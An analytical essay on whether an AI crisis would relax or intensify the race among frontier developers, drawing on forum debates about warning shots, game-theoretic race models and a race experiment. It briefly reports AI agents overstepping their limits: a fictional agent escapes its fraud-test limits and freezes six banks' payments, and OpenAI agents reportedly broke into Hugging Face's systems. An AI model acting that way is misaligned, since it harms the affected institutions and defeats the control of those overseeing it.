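# Whether an AI crisis would relax or intensify competitive pressure on developers

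## The question, its terms and the two main answers

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build the most capable general AI models. They compete for customers, staff and capital, and the governments of the United States and China treat a lead in AI as a source of national strength. An AI crisis is an event involving AI that is serious and visible enough to change what governments or companies treat as urgent. Researchers and commentators disagree about how such a crisis would affect the competition. Some expect fear and public anger to slow the developers down. Others expect governments and investors to decide that letting a rival get such a powerful technology first is too dangerous, and to push developers to move faster.

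Suppose a fictional developer, Halden, rents out an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision. A bank uses the agent to test its fraud filter. The agent bypasses the test's limits, enters the payment systems of six banks and freezes transfers for two days. Halden's engineers want to delay the company's next model by four months while outside testers look for the same behaviour. That delay would be a costly safety measure, a precaution that takes noticeable time, money or capability from the developer that adopts it. Halden's main rival plans to release a new model in six weeks.

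### Competitive pressure

Competitive pressure is the loss a developer or state expects if it slows down while its rivals do not. If Halden's managers expect to lose $2 billion of business by waiting alone, and $300 million if every rival waits as well, the competitive pressure on Halden is $2 billion. Because the expected loss is smaller when rivals also wait, developers who want to slow down often ask others to join them. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described a growing agreement among American AI builders that progress may soon call for a slowdown, and that no single lab can risk starting one alone. That week, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement urging the US government to support international work on the tools for pacing AI, which means deliberately slowing the rate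 at which the most capable models improve without stopping work on them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the statement does not ask for a pause.

States face a version of the same problem. Shakeel Hashim, editor of Transformer, distinguished competition between American companies from competition between countries in a comment that Scott Alexander quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. The US government could resolve the competition between American companies by regulating all of them, but it cannot regulate China, and each country would suspect the other of cheating on a treaty.

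Investors add to the pressure because they can turn a delay of a few months into a permanent loss of position. Alexander expected that if one lab stopped alone, its researchers would leave for other labs, it would lose its funding for computing, and the cloud providers would sell the capacity to someone else. He guessed that removing any one company would slow the field by less than 10%, and thought it might even speed the field up, since the leading project would end up with more talent and more computers.

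A crisis relaxes competitive pressure if it makes going slowly less of a disadvantage. Customers might start to distrust anyone who releases models quickly, which would lead the whole field to release more slowly. Or a rule might bind all rivals at once, so that no developer has to wait alone. In a September 2026 letter, the lead lawmakers behind three American state AI safety laws asked for an arrangement of this kind, calling on every frontier lab to join a mutually agreed framework for pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026). A crisis intensifies the pressure if it makes going slowly more of a disadvantage. Investors and governments might pour money into rivals, developers might bring release dates forward and hide their near misses, and officials might waive rules for projects they think the country needs.

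One company's pause is poor evidence that the pressure has fallen. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A company can pause even if it expects to lose as much as before, or more, because it has become willing to bear the loss for a time. Pressure between companies could also fall while pressure between states rises. For example, a strict American law would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from each other but leave both exposed to Chinese developers.

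### Three kinds of news

Whether an accident leaves developers with more or less to lose by slowing down depends partly on what people think it has taught them, and they may draw different lessons. Halden's investigators publish a report on the frozen payments. A banking regulator reads in it that the company could neither foresee nor stop what its own agent did. For the regulator, the report is news of danger, meaning how likely the technology is to fail or do harm. A defence ministry official notices in the same report that one program got into six protected payment systems in a weekend, without help. For the official, it is news of power, meaning how much the technology can do for whoever holds it. Halden's main rival had thought the two companies were level, but its engineers know that their own agent would have failed at the first bank. For them, the report is news of a rival's lead,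 meaning how far a competitor has come.

News of danger gives a competitor a reason to slow down only if that competitor expects a shared loss, meaning harm from a disaster that falls on every competitor, whoever caused it. If the next accident would ruin only Halden, the rival can carry on and wait for Halden's customers. News of power raises the first-mover advantage, the extra gain from reaching a capability before the rival does. Those who are behind learn from news of a rival's lead that they have less time than they thought. The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 gave Americans this last kind of news without an accident.

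People also reinterpret one kind of news as another. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, concluded from the breach of his company that "defenders need the same capabilities", which turns a danger from AI into a reason to spread AI faster. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) observed that an American model had attacked an American company, which then used a Chinese model to defend itself, and that the episode fits poorly with any simple tally of which nation leads. The law professor Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, reported another interpretation popular among security specialists, that OpenAI had been careless in switching off safeguards and building a poor enclosure. A rival that accepts this interpretation can treat the breach as news about one company and condemn OpenAI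 without changing its own practices.

### The debate over warning shots

Most of the argument about AI crises began years before the breach, in debates about "warning shots" on the online forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI event, short of irreversible catastrophe, that reveals a larger danger. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a forum post from early 2026, restricts the term to public displays of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its makers did not intend. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* calls a warning shot convincing only if more than half of policy-makers then want to stop AI development. That definition can't be used to test whether warning shots change policy, because it already requires most policy-makers to support a stop.

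*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (2022), by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer lc, made the boldest case that a disaster would slow AI. Others had argued that governments would respond poorly to an AI disaster because they did little to prevent the next pandemic after COVID killed millions. lc replied that a pandemic is a natural event with nobody obvious to punish, while a reactor or an AI system has a maker. lc's precedent was the 1979 partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. No deaths were conclusively linked to the accident, yet by lc's account it let anti-nuclear activists win rules so heavy that new American plants stopped making economic sense. If journalists could blame mass deaths on a large technology company, lc expected politicians to compete in condemning it, the company to close its AI research, and Congress to create an agency that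 regulates AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. lc did not expect this response to be wise, and compared it to the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, which included a war in the wrong country as well as large and lasting new institutions.

A commenter named TekhneMakre asked how such a ban could work when anyone can order the chips and copy code for free, and a banned laboratory can reopen under a less conspicuous name. lc answered that the rules could work without preventing every evasion. lc argued that American drug regulation slows medicine everywhere because so much of the world's innovation happens in America, and that researchers who move abroad to escape the rules lose their funding. But lc conceded that a ban on whatever resembled the last accident might cause only a short delay.

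The argument is weakest on rivalry with other countries. Another commenter, Bucky, pointed out that a ban on reactors in the United States protects Americans from meltdowns whatever anyone else builds. A ban on AI in one country gives no such protection. Jackson Wagner expected a warning shot to crush the most advanced projects and others to replace them later, abroad or in secret. burmesetheater noted that nuclear regulation had left military programmes largely alone, so the AI equivalent might stop the public from buying chips while the big laboratories carried on. Three Mile Island therefore supports lc's view of what an angry public can do to a domestic industry, but it is much weaker evidence about an industry that the military wants.

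It may also remain unclear who is to blame. Donald Hobson imagined a nuclear warhead going off in a city, with experts disagreeing about whether the cause was a rogue AI, human hackers, terrorists or an accident. In his scenario, the evidence a year later points to an AI, but nobody knows which one, and the story is no longer in the news.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected little from governments even after a clear warning. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022), he treated COVID as a practice run for such a warning. His example was gain-of-function research, which gives viruses new abilities, such as spreading more easily, in order to study them. A leak could start a pandemic, and Soares thought only a handful of enthusiasts supported the research. He argued that if tens of millions of deaths did not lead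 the world to ban it, no accident will lead the world to restrain AI, which has enormous economic forces behind it.

His readers debated the inference. Fabian Schimpf observed that governments officially traced COVID to animals, so they did not see it as a warning about laboratories. Rob Bensinger answered that governments had also neglected vaccine production, which would help against natural viruses too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, thought one failure proved little, because a government can manage a hard task and bungle an easier one, but this gave him only about 10% hope. Kaj Sotala recalled research by Anders Sandberg as showing that "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them", as with chemical weapons and human cloning. People plainly do want AI, and every accident that shows how powerful it is makes them want it more.

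The commenter Vaniver complicates Soares's picture of governments that do nothing. After an uproar over gain-of-function research in 2011, the United States suspended funding for it in 2014, then let the suspension lapse, and a 2021 Senate bill to make it permanent stalled. In August 2025, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky acknowledged in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the US government again seemed inclined to stop funding such work, though with almost no coordination between countries. So alarm did lead to restrictions, but they were intermittent and limited to the United States.

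Two AI safety researchers, Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, thought So8res had focused on the wrong audience. They looked instead to the AI companies, some of which already worried about the risks and might work more on safety after a scare. Thomas Larsen thought there was about an 80% chance that a warning shot would bring more resources for alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend) and more caution about new capabilities. Another commenter, habryka, offered to bet against him. OpenAI's partial pause has since given Hubinger and Shah some support. Axios reported that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wrote in 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". But a frightened company must still consider Halden's $2 billion, and Astral Codex Ten, despite Alexander's sympathy for a slowdown,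 advised labs to campaign for a joint one rather than stop alone.

Other replies to Soares were more pessimistic than his post. The commenter jacob_cannell argued that the real precedent was the atomic bomb. When scientists warned that a potentially world-ending weapon was within reach, Western governments believed them and built it as fast as they could. LawrenceC argued that officials like measures they already know how to carry out, which for AI include spending heavily on computing power to race harder and imposing sanctions to hold other countries back. LawrenceC meant this partly as a reason to hope that governments would act at all, but both measures could increase competitive pressure because a rival state would see them as signs of a race.

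Yudkowsky and Soares described how AI companies might use a disaster to their advantage. If a terrorist used AI to design a plague, the companies could say that the danger had always been AI in the wrong hands, and that they must now rush to build AI that defends against plagues. *Will there be warning shots?* argues that any system clumsy enough to cause a survivable disaster will be much weaker than the feared superintelligence, so a remedy for the disaster need not address the larger danger. Klonick also warned of rules with the wrong target, so both sides can agree that a crisis will produce bad rules, but her concern was nearly the reverse. She argued that talk of unstoppable machines leads Congress towards emergency shutdown powers when it should require incident reports, audits and liability from companies that cut corners.

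Yudkowsky and Soares did allow that politicians who had prepared a ban on superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster to enact it. Similarly, some American officials who had wanted to topple the government of Iraq before September 11 used the attacks to do it, although Iraq had little to do with them.

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal (Krueger is also a member of the research institute Mila), rejects the premise that governments need a disaster at all. In *Warning Shots: A Theory*, Krueger argues that people compare AI with the wrong cases. Politicians could afford to wait for a reactor accident or a terrorist attack because their own lives were not clearly at stake. A single AI incident could kill everyone, leaders included, and nothing guarantees a smaller one beforehand. Leaders who grasp this, he reasons, will take AI as seriously as a possible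 war. What they lack is attention and understanding, and Yudkowsky and Soares name the same obstacle in *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*

Krueger's best comparison is nuclear weapons, whose force governments recognised before anyone had set one off. He adds that after the Second World War, Washington and Moscow both professed to want complete disarmament but failed to agree on the details. jacob_cannell uses the same precedent, and it supports jacob_cannell's case better, because the governments that understood the bomb early also built it early, and the disarmament they professed to want never happened. Fear for their own lives gives leaders a reason for restraint if they think the technology will kill its owner, but leaders who think it will kill the owner's enemies have every reason to hurry. Political scientists call it securitisation when an issue is presented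 as a threat to national survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. Those measures can include a crash programme as well as a treaty.

Bensinger, in his reply to lc, thought it entirely plausible that a warning shot would delay advanced AI and entirely plausible that it would hasten it. As a verdict on the forum debate that seems right, because the participants had almost no AI accidents to reason from. Their disagreement does rest on claims that models, experiments and history can test:

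- If the public can clearly blame a company for a disaster, the resulting rules bind its competitors as well. Cases in which the guilty company shrank and its rivals took over the business would count against this.
- Restraint in one company or country moves the work elsewhere. If that is true, outsiders should have gained ground after past accidents and bans.
- When one event carries both news of danger and news of power, states act on the power. This predicts crash programmes after frightening demonstrations, and few treaties until both sides have the weapon.
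- Measures adopted in alarm fade within a few years, or fix the last accident and miss the next.
- Competitors who expect to share the loss from a disaster will hold back, even without having lived through one. Race models can show when this would be rational, and experiments whether people behave that way.

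## What race models predict when a disaster looks more likely or more costly

A race model is a mathematical game with a few players, a list of what each can do, and a payoff for every combination of choices. The modeller looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no player would want to change alone. Such a model can help work out whether slowing down after an alarming event would benefit a developer, and which facts about the race determine this, but it cannot predict what a frightened executive will do next week. Most of these models describe a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do.

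An accident can raise people's estimate of how likely a disaster is, or of how much harm it would do. One recent model implies that the amount of harm has no effect on how careful competitors are, although common sense suggests that an increase in either estimate should make them more careful.

### A loss that cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, imagines two players who could each deploy an AGI. The first to deploy becomes the leader and pays an investment cost, I. With probability π the system turns out safe and produces a value V, of which the follower gets a share S and the leader keeps the rest. With probability 1 − π the system is unsafe and causes a shared loss, which costs each player D. Their expected payoffs are:

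Leader: L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: F = SπV − (1 − π)D

A player wants to go first as soon as L exceeds F. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, stands in both lines, so it disappears when the player compares them. What remains is the condition (1 − 2S)πV > I. The lowest value at which a player will rush to deploy, which Tan calls the preemption threshold, is therefore:

V_P = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

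This formula doesn't include D, so for a given chance of failure, the decision is the same whether a disaster kills a thousand people or a billion.

D comes back if the player asks whether deploying is worth more than nothing. Setting L to zero gives the break-even threshold:

V_S = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

As D grows, V_S rises and V_P does not change. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region". In this region, a player deploys at an expected loss because it expects to lose even more by letting the rival deploy. Each extra unit of D widens the gap V_S − V_P by (1 − π)/((1 − S)π).

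For example, suppose the investment is 1 and everything else is measured in multiples of it. The leader takes the whole prize (S = 0), and the system has an even chance of being safe (π = 0.5), so V_P is 2. If a disaster would cost each player 10, V_S is 12. Now suppose an accident convinces both players that a disaster would cost them 40. V_S rises to 42, but V_P is still 2. If the system is worth 8, the leader expects to lose 2 and the follower 5 before the accident. Afterwards they expect to lose 17 and 20, so going first is still better by 3.

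Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that does not strike first keeps the peace and loses nothing. The follower's payoff is therefore zero, and the threshold for a first strike rises with D. In the AGI race, a player who holds back faces the same chance of ruin from the rival's deployment. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* applies the argument to Washington and Beijing. On this view, both know the technology is unsafe but fear the other side's success more.

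The prediction depends almost entirely on that assumption about waiting. In Tan's model, a player can choose who deploys but can't prevent deployment altogether. Tan defends this by saying that the model describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate.

Given this assumption, Tan concludes that a warning shot could slow the race only if it frightened governments into changing the payoffs. His examples of warning shots are a trading agent that sets off a market crash, a program that balances a power grid by cutting off hospitals, and a pathogen that someone designs with freely available models. Such an event may lead both players to raise their estimate of D, but D doesn't affect the decision to go first.

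### When failure looks more likely

Tan treats a warning shot mainly as news about a disaster's severity, D, but people can also learn from a program that blacks out a hospital how likely such programs are to fail. That likelihood does affect the preemption threshold, V_P. If the accident lowers π, the believed probability of safe success, from 0.5 to 0.25, V_P doubles from 2 to 4. A developer with a system worth 3 would have deployed it before the accident but will wait afterward. An unsafe system earns its owner nothing, so a lower π reduces the expected gain from going first, whereas a higher D hurts leader and follower alike.

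| | π | D | V_P | V_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the accident | 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Disaster looks costlier | 0.5 | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| Disaster looks likelier | 0.25 | 10 | 4 | 34 |

So the claim that warning shots will not slow the race is too strong, even within Tan's model, though the delay may be short. If the system's value doubles every year, halving π postpones deployment by at most a year, and not at all if the system is already worth 8. The suicide region also grows, from values between 2 and 12 to values between 4 and 34.

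News that AI is powerful has the opposite effect. With S at zero, a player compares πV with I, so an accident that halves π and doubles V does not change the decision. Halden's frozen payments could easily do both, since the banking regulator would lower π and the defence official would raise V.

### After an accident at a rival's laboratory

So far both players have held the same view of how safe an AGI would be. Tan also considers a player who thinks its own system safer than the rival's. With S at zero, its threshold becomes:

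V = (I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self

Here D no longer cancels, and a larger D lowers the threshold for deploying. Suppose D is 10 and Halden's rival used to give both companies an even chance of building a safe system, which put its threshold at 2. After the bank incident, the rival's managers cut their estimate for Halden to 0.45 and leave their own at 0.5. Their threshold falls to 1. If they cut Halden to 0.4, it falls to zero, and they would deploy a worthless system just to stop Halden from deploying first. With D at 40, a difference of 0.025 between the two estimates is enough to bring the threshold to zero. Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium, and he cites Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the heads of xAI and Anthropic, among the AI executives who have justified racing in this way. After the Hugging Face breach, security specialists who blamed OpenAI's carelessness gave its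 competitors this kind of reason to race.

Tan works through only the case where a developer thinks itself safer than its rival, but the formula also covers the opposite case. If Halden's engineers now put their own chance at 0.4 and the rival's at 0.5, Halden's threshold rises to 5, or to 12.5 if D is 40. A developer who thinks itself the more dangerous of the two therefore becomes more careful as the disaster grows. But the game ends with the first deployment, so the lower threshold determines the outcome, and that threshold belongs to the company that didn't have the accident.

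### Liability and prize-sharing

The cancelling suggests its own remedies. One is to give the leader a loss that the follower doesn't share. Tan proposes that a developer post capital before deployment, in a catastrophe bond or an escrow account, and forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. The preemption threshold then becomes:

V = (I + (1 − π)D_private) / ((1 − 2S)π)

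In the example with D at 10, a private liability of 10 raises the threshold from 2 to 12, the old break-even point. A liability of 20 raises it to 22, the value at which the two players together break even, since each would lose 10 in a disaster. Tan therefore recommends a liability of twice D. He concedes that nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that the rule suits large but survivable disasters, where even a partial deposit raises the threshold.

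Tan says the developer forfeits the deposit whenever it deploys without a certificate, whether or not a disaster follows, but in his formula it forfeits the deposit only with probability 1 − π. If forfeiture is certain, a deposit of 10 in this example has the same effect as a deposit of 20 under the formula, so the practical rule may be less demanding than it looks.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a different scheme, in which competing firms share whatever part of a large liability the firm at fault cannot pay. If the leader and follower split that bill equally, it would cancel out of Tan's formula, just as D does. But firms that must pay for each other's disasters have a reason to monitor one another and share safety technology. The scheme relies on this incentive, which Tan's model leaves out.

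The other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower is sure of half (S = 0.5), going first has no advantage and V_P becomes infinite. Tan suggests a windfall clause, a commitment made in advance to hand over part of the profits from AGI. The share that brings the leader's decision into line with the joint interest is:

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

The required share is about 45% when D is 10 and 49% when D is 40. A modest profit-sharing scheme is therefore not enough, and a frightening event raises the required share. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, studied a less demanding bargain, in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology in exchange for the leader's other discoveries. When the rewards of supremacy are high, this bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too wide nor too narrow.

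### Games in which both sides can hold back

Severity starts to matter again when a model gives the players the option that nobody rushes. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. The country that reaches AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates has a lower chance, x. If either country accelerates, both suffer a shared loss, c.

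Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| Own pace | Rival's pace | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 66 | 46 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 34 | 14 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50 | 30 |

When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both accelerate and get 50 each, although they would get 60 each if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios and others see in the AI industry. When c is 30, a country that accelerates against a cautious rival gets 46 instead of 60, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. Economists call this a coordination game. The change happens when c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected gain from accelerating alone, which is 16 here.

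In the lower two rows, c cancels out, as in Tan's model. If its rival is already accelerating, a country gains 16 by accelerating too, whether c is 10, 30 or 3,000. In both models, then, the best response to a rival who races is to race. The models differ in whether they treat the rival's racing as fixed or as a choice that could still change. In the RAND model, a scare cannot produce restraint by itself, because mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large c becomes, though the scare does make an agreement stable once both sides have reached it.

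An accident must also alarm both sides. If it persuades Washington that c is 30 while Beijing still thinks it is 10, Beijing will accelerate regardless, and Washington's best reply is to accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress common knowledge of the risk and ways of verifying restraint. Their c is a single number for expected cost, so it does not distinguish a more likely disaster from a more severe one.

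The RAND report includes a version of the game with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and both countries earn smaller returns until it does. Countries can more easily hold back in this version if AGI is probably far off and cautious development earns good returns in the meantime. So as long as the gain from racing exceeds c, an event that makes AGI look closer weakens restraint. The report notes as a limitation that haste might cause minor accidents, and that a public backlash could then stall the country that hurried. In the model's terms, x would rise towards 0.5 and the gain from accelerating would shrink. This is a smaller version of lc's argument about Three Mile Island, and it doesn't require anyone to change their beliefs about catastrophe.

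A 2026 LessWrong post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates how likely doom must be before restraint can hold. If the other side pauses, building alone brings either victory, worth W, or doom, with a loss of D. Building stops being attractive once the probability of doom passes W/(W + D). For someone who thinks doom is as bad as victory is good, the cutoff is 50%. It is 10% if they think doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if they think it is 99 times as bad. The cutoff doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. A warning shot that makes doom look worse can thus turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game of trust even if nobody changes their estimate of the odds, which is the reverse of Tan's result.

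In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly argue that the usual reason for states to race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, also makes the race extremely dangerous. They conclude that a state that values survival should race only if it expects others to. Giving states more options can worsen the outcome. In Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the United States and China can sabotage each other, and in the single-round game both do, although cooperation would bring the highest growth. Experiments such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) can test whether people actually speed up when a rival does.

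### Firms that watch each other

Developers release a model every few months, look at what the others have released, and adjust. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. There is no risk as long as the leading firm's technology stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible, and its likelihood stays the same or rises as the technology pulls further ahead.

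The main result compares the risk with the profit from speed. Suppose safety research moves at half the top speed of development. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. If both firms race instead of keeping level with safety research, each gains extra profit growth of 0.5. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up profit growth of 1, because its own progress slows while its rival's still lowers its profits. The outcome depends on how these two figures compare with the effective hazard, a summary of the risk that the firms run by racing. Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint from a level start is not. Between 0.5 and 1, the firms may end up racing or pacing. Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing no longer is.

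In this model, a more likely disaster favours restraint, even though both firms share the loss and care only about profit. The loss doesn't cancel out of the leader's decision because the risk depends on the best technology in existence. A leader who pauses therefore lowers the danger for both firms, at least until the rival catches up. In Tan's model, the leader can't do this because the rival would immediately deploy the same dangerous system.

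In the middle range, a leading firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm with a small lead, at a hazard of 0.9, that could slow down until its rival catches up. If the rival will also slow down from then on, the leader does better by slowing down. If the rival will never slow down, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of current profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing, so it keeps racing for a gain of 1.5%.

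A crisis could also reveal that safety research is much further behind than anyone thought. In this model, that can eliminate the case for a pause, because the leader would have to wait for safety to catch up, with no growth and continued exposure to the risks of the technology it has already built. If the gap is too large, the leader does better by continuing to race. A pause is therefore easiest to sustain when the warning comes early, while the gap is still small.

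Secrecy also matters, because a firm that can hide its newest models for some time before release can break an agreement and build a lead before the other firm notices. In the middle range of risk, pacing survives only if models stay hidden for a short enough time. Above that range, it survives however long they stay hidden, because the danger alone is enough to make firms hold back.

In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), asks why firms with such preferences might still fail to stop. In its model, stopping is permanent and ends all further risk. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and both know the other to be rational, development never goes beyond the point where the hazard overtakes the proportional gain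 in profit from one more step. If each suspects that the other may be a fanatic who will never stop, the outcome depends on trust. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster, while with a moderate amount, stopping at once and racing to ruin are both possible. Quicker detection does not always help, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait before stopping itself.

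An accident may damage trust between developers. If Halden's rivals conclude that its managers are reckless, they may agree that the technology is dangerous but still be less willing to stop than before. The greater sense of danger and the lower trust then have opposite effects on their willingness to stop, and the model cannot predict which is larger.

### Precautions, secrets and grudges

In the models so far, players mostly choose when to deploy or how fast to move. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team instead chooses how carefully to build. It picks a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

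Consider a team that knows nobody's capability, its own included, and trims its safety by a sliver. It wins slightly more often, which is worth s × e each time, and it takes a slightly larger risk in the one case out of n in which it would have won anyway. Balancing these gives:

s = μ / (en)

where μ is the range of capabilities among the teams, and so a measure of how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. The formula holds until s reaches its maximum of 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

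In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the severity of a disaster affects a team's enmity, which is the gap in value between winning and losing to a rival, divided by the gap between winning and a disaster. Suppose a team values its own success at 10, a rival's at 2 and a disaster at 0. Its enmity is 8 out of 10, or 0.8, and two such teams choose a safety level of 0.625. If an accident convinces them that a disaster would be worth −10, the same gap of 8 is now out of 20, so their enmity falls to 0.4 and both teams take every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their definitions. The shared disaster again cancels when a team compares winning with losing, but it still counts when the team considers the risk that its own victory will end badly. The team controls that risk in this model, whereas Tan's players take π as given when they deploy.

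A crisis may also arouse hostility, which would undo the effect. If politicians respond to an accident by describing the other country's success as a calamity, hostility (e in the model) rises and developers take fewer precautions.

When every team can see every other's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by the level of enmity. With enmity at 0.8, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.5, and a lead of 0.1 gives 0.125. Teams in this model are always safest when they know nothing about capabilities. An incident report that lets competitors work out how good a company's agent is can therefore speed up a close race. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this by finding that rivals compete less when they discover they are far apart and cut more corners when they discover they are close. Tan expects a verification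 system to work the same way, calming the race while everyone is far from the goal but possibly setting off a sprint when a laggard sees that the leader is about to finish.

The results above assume a shared loss, but *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a disaster that hits only the reckless developer, which loses everything it has gained. Developers in this model copy whichever strategy earns more. If unsafe work is s times as fast as safe work, they switch to safe work once the probability of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). For work that goes twice as fast, that threshold is 83%. Below 50%, unsafe work is also better for society. Between 50% and 83%, society would be better off with safe work, but developers still choose unsafe work. A warning that raised the believed risk from 40% to 60% would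 therefore put developers' interests in conflict with society's without changing what developers do. If the prize for haste is large enough, even a loss borne only by the reckless developer deters unsafe work only when that loss is nearly certain.

### The number of competitors

Most of these models have two players, but Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) vary the number of firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its budget into speed. Above a critical number of firms, the expected value of AGI to them turns from positive to negative, yet they keep racing.

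Wioletta Dziuda explained the reason in an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026). A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The result is again Tan's suicide region, but here it depends on how many firms are competing, so a regulator could move the industry out of it by reducing their number. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer when there are few competitors and more dangerous when there are many.

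Unlike Tan's players, firms in the Chicago model respond to one another's caution. If one firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer course, the others should slow down too, and all may be better off. Astral Codex Ten's warning against stopping alone was about a lab that leaves the race, whereas a firm in this model stays in the race and spends more on safety, which gives competitors less reason to hurry. After an accident, it is hard to make that commitment believable, since competitors will suspect that the firm plans to return to full speed once the attention has passed.

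In the Chicago model, the race becomes slower and safer if an accident ruins one developer and the same total resources are split among those that remain. Scott Alexander, by contrast, thought that a lab's exit might speed up the field. In the model, a crisis is dangerous if it adds competitors, for instance by persuading several governments to start their own AGI projects. The exception is a public project that puts safety first, because it would give private firms reason to be more careful too.

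## How people behave in experiments and simulated crises

The players in race models work out every payoff and expect their rivals to do the same. To check whether people behave like that, researchers can pay volunteers to play a simplified race or ask officials to act out an invented disaster. Paid games allow clean comparisons but are very different from an AI crisis. The exercises with officials are more like a real crisis, though they seldom show what caused the players' choices.

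### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people recruited online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. Players could see each other's past moves, progress and risk.

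If both players chose Safe in a round, each earned 1 token, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. Whoever had gone further at the end won 100 tokens, worth £2, and players who tied shared them. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose all their earnings from the race in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% chance of losing everything.

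Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a player's attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play. Neither prediction held. Among the 338 people in the main analysis, the 60% and 90% groups both chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. With a sample of this size, the study could have missed a true difference of five or six percentage points, but probably not a large one.

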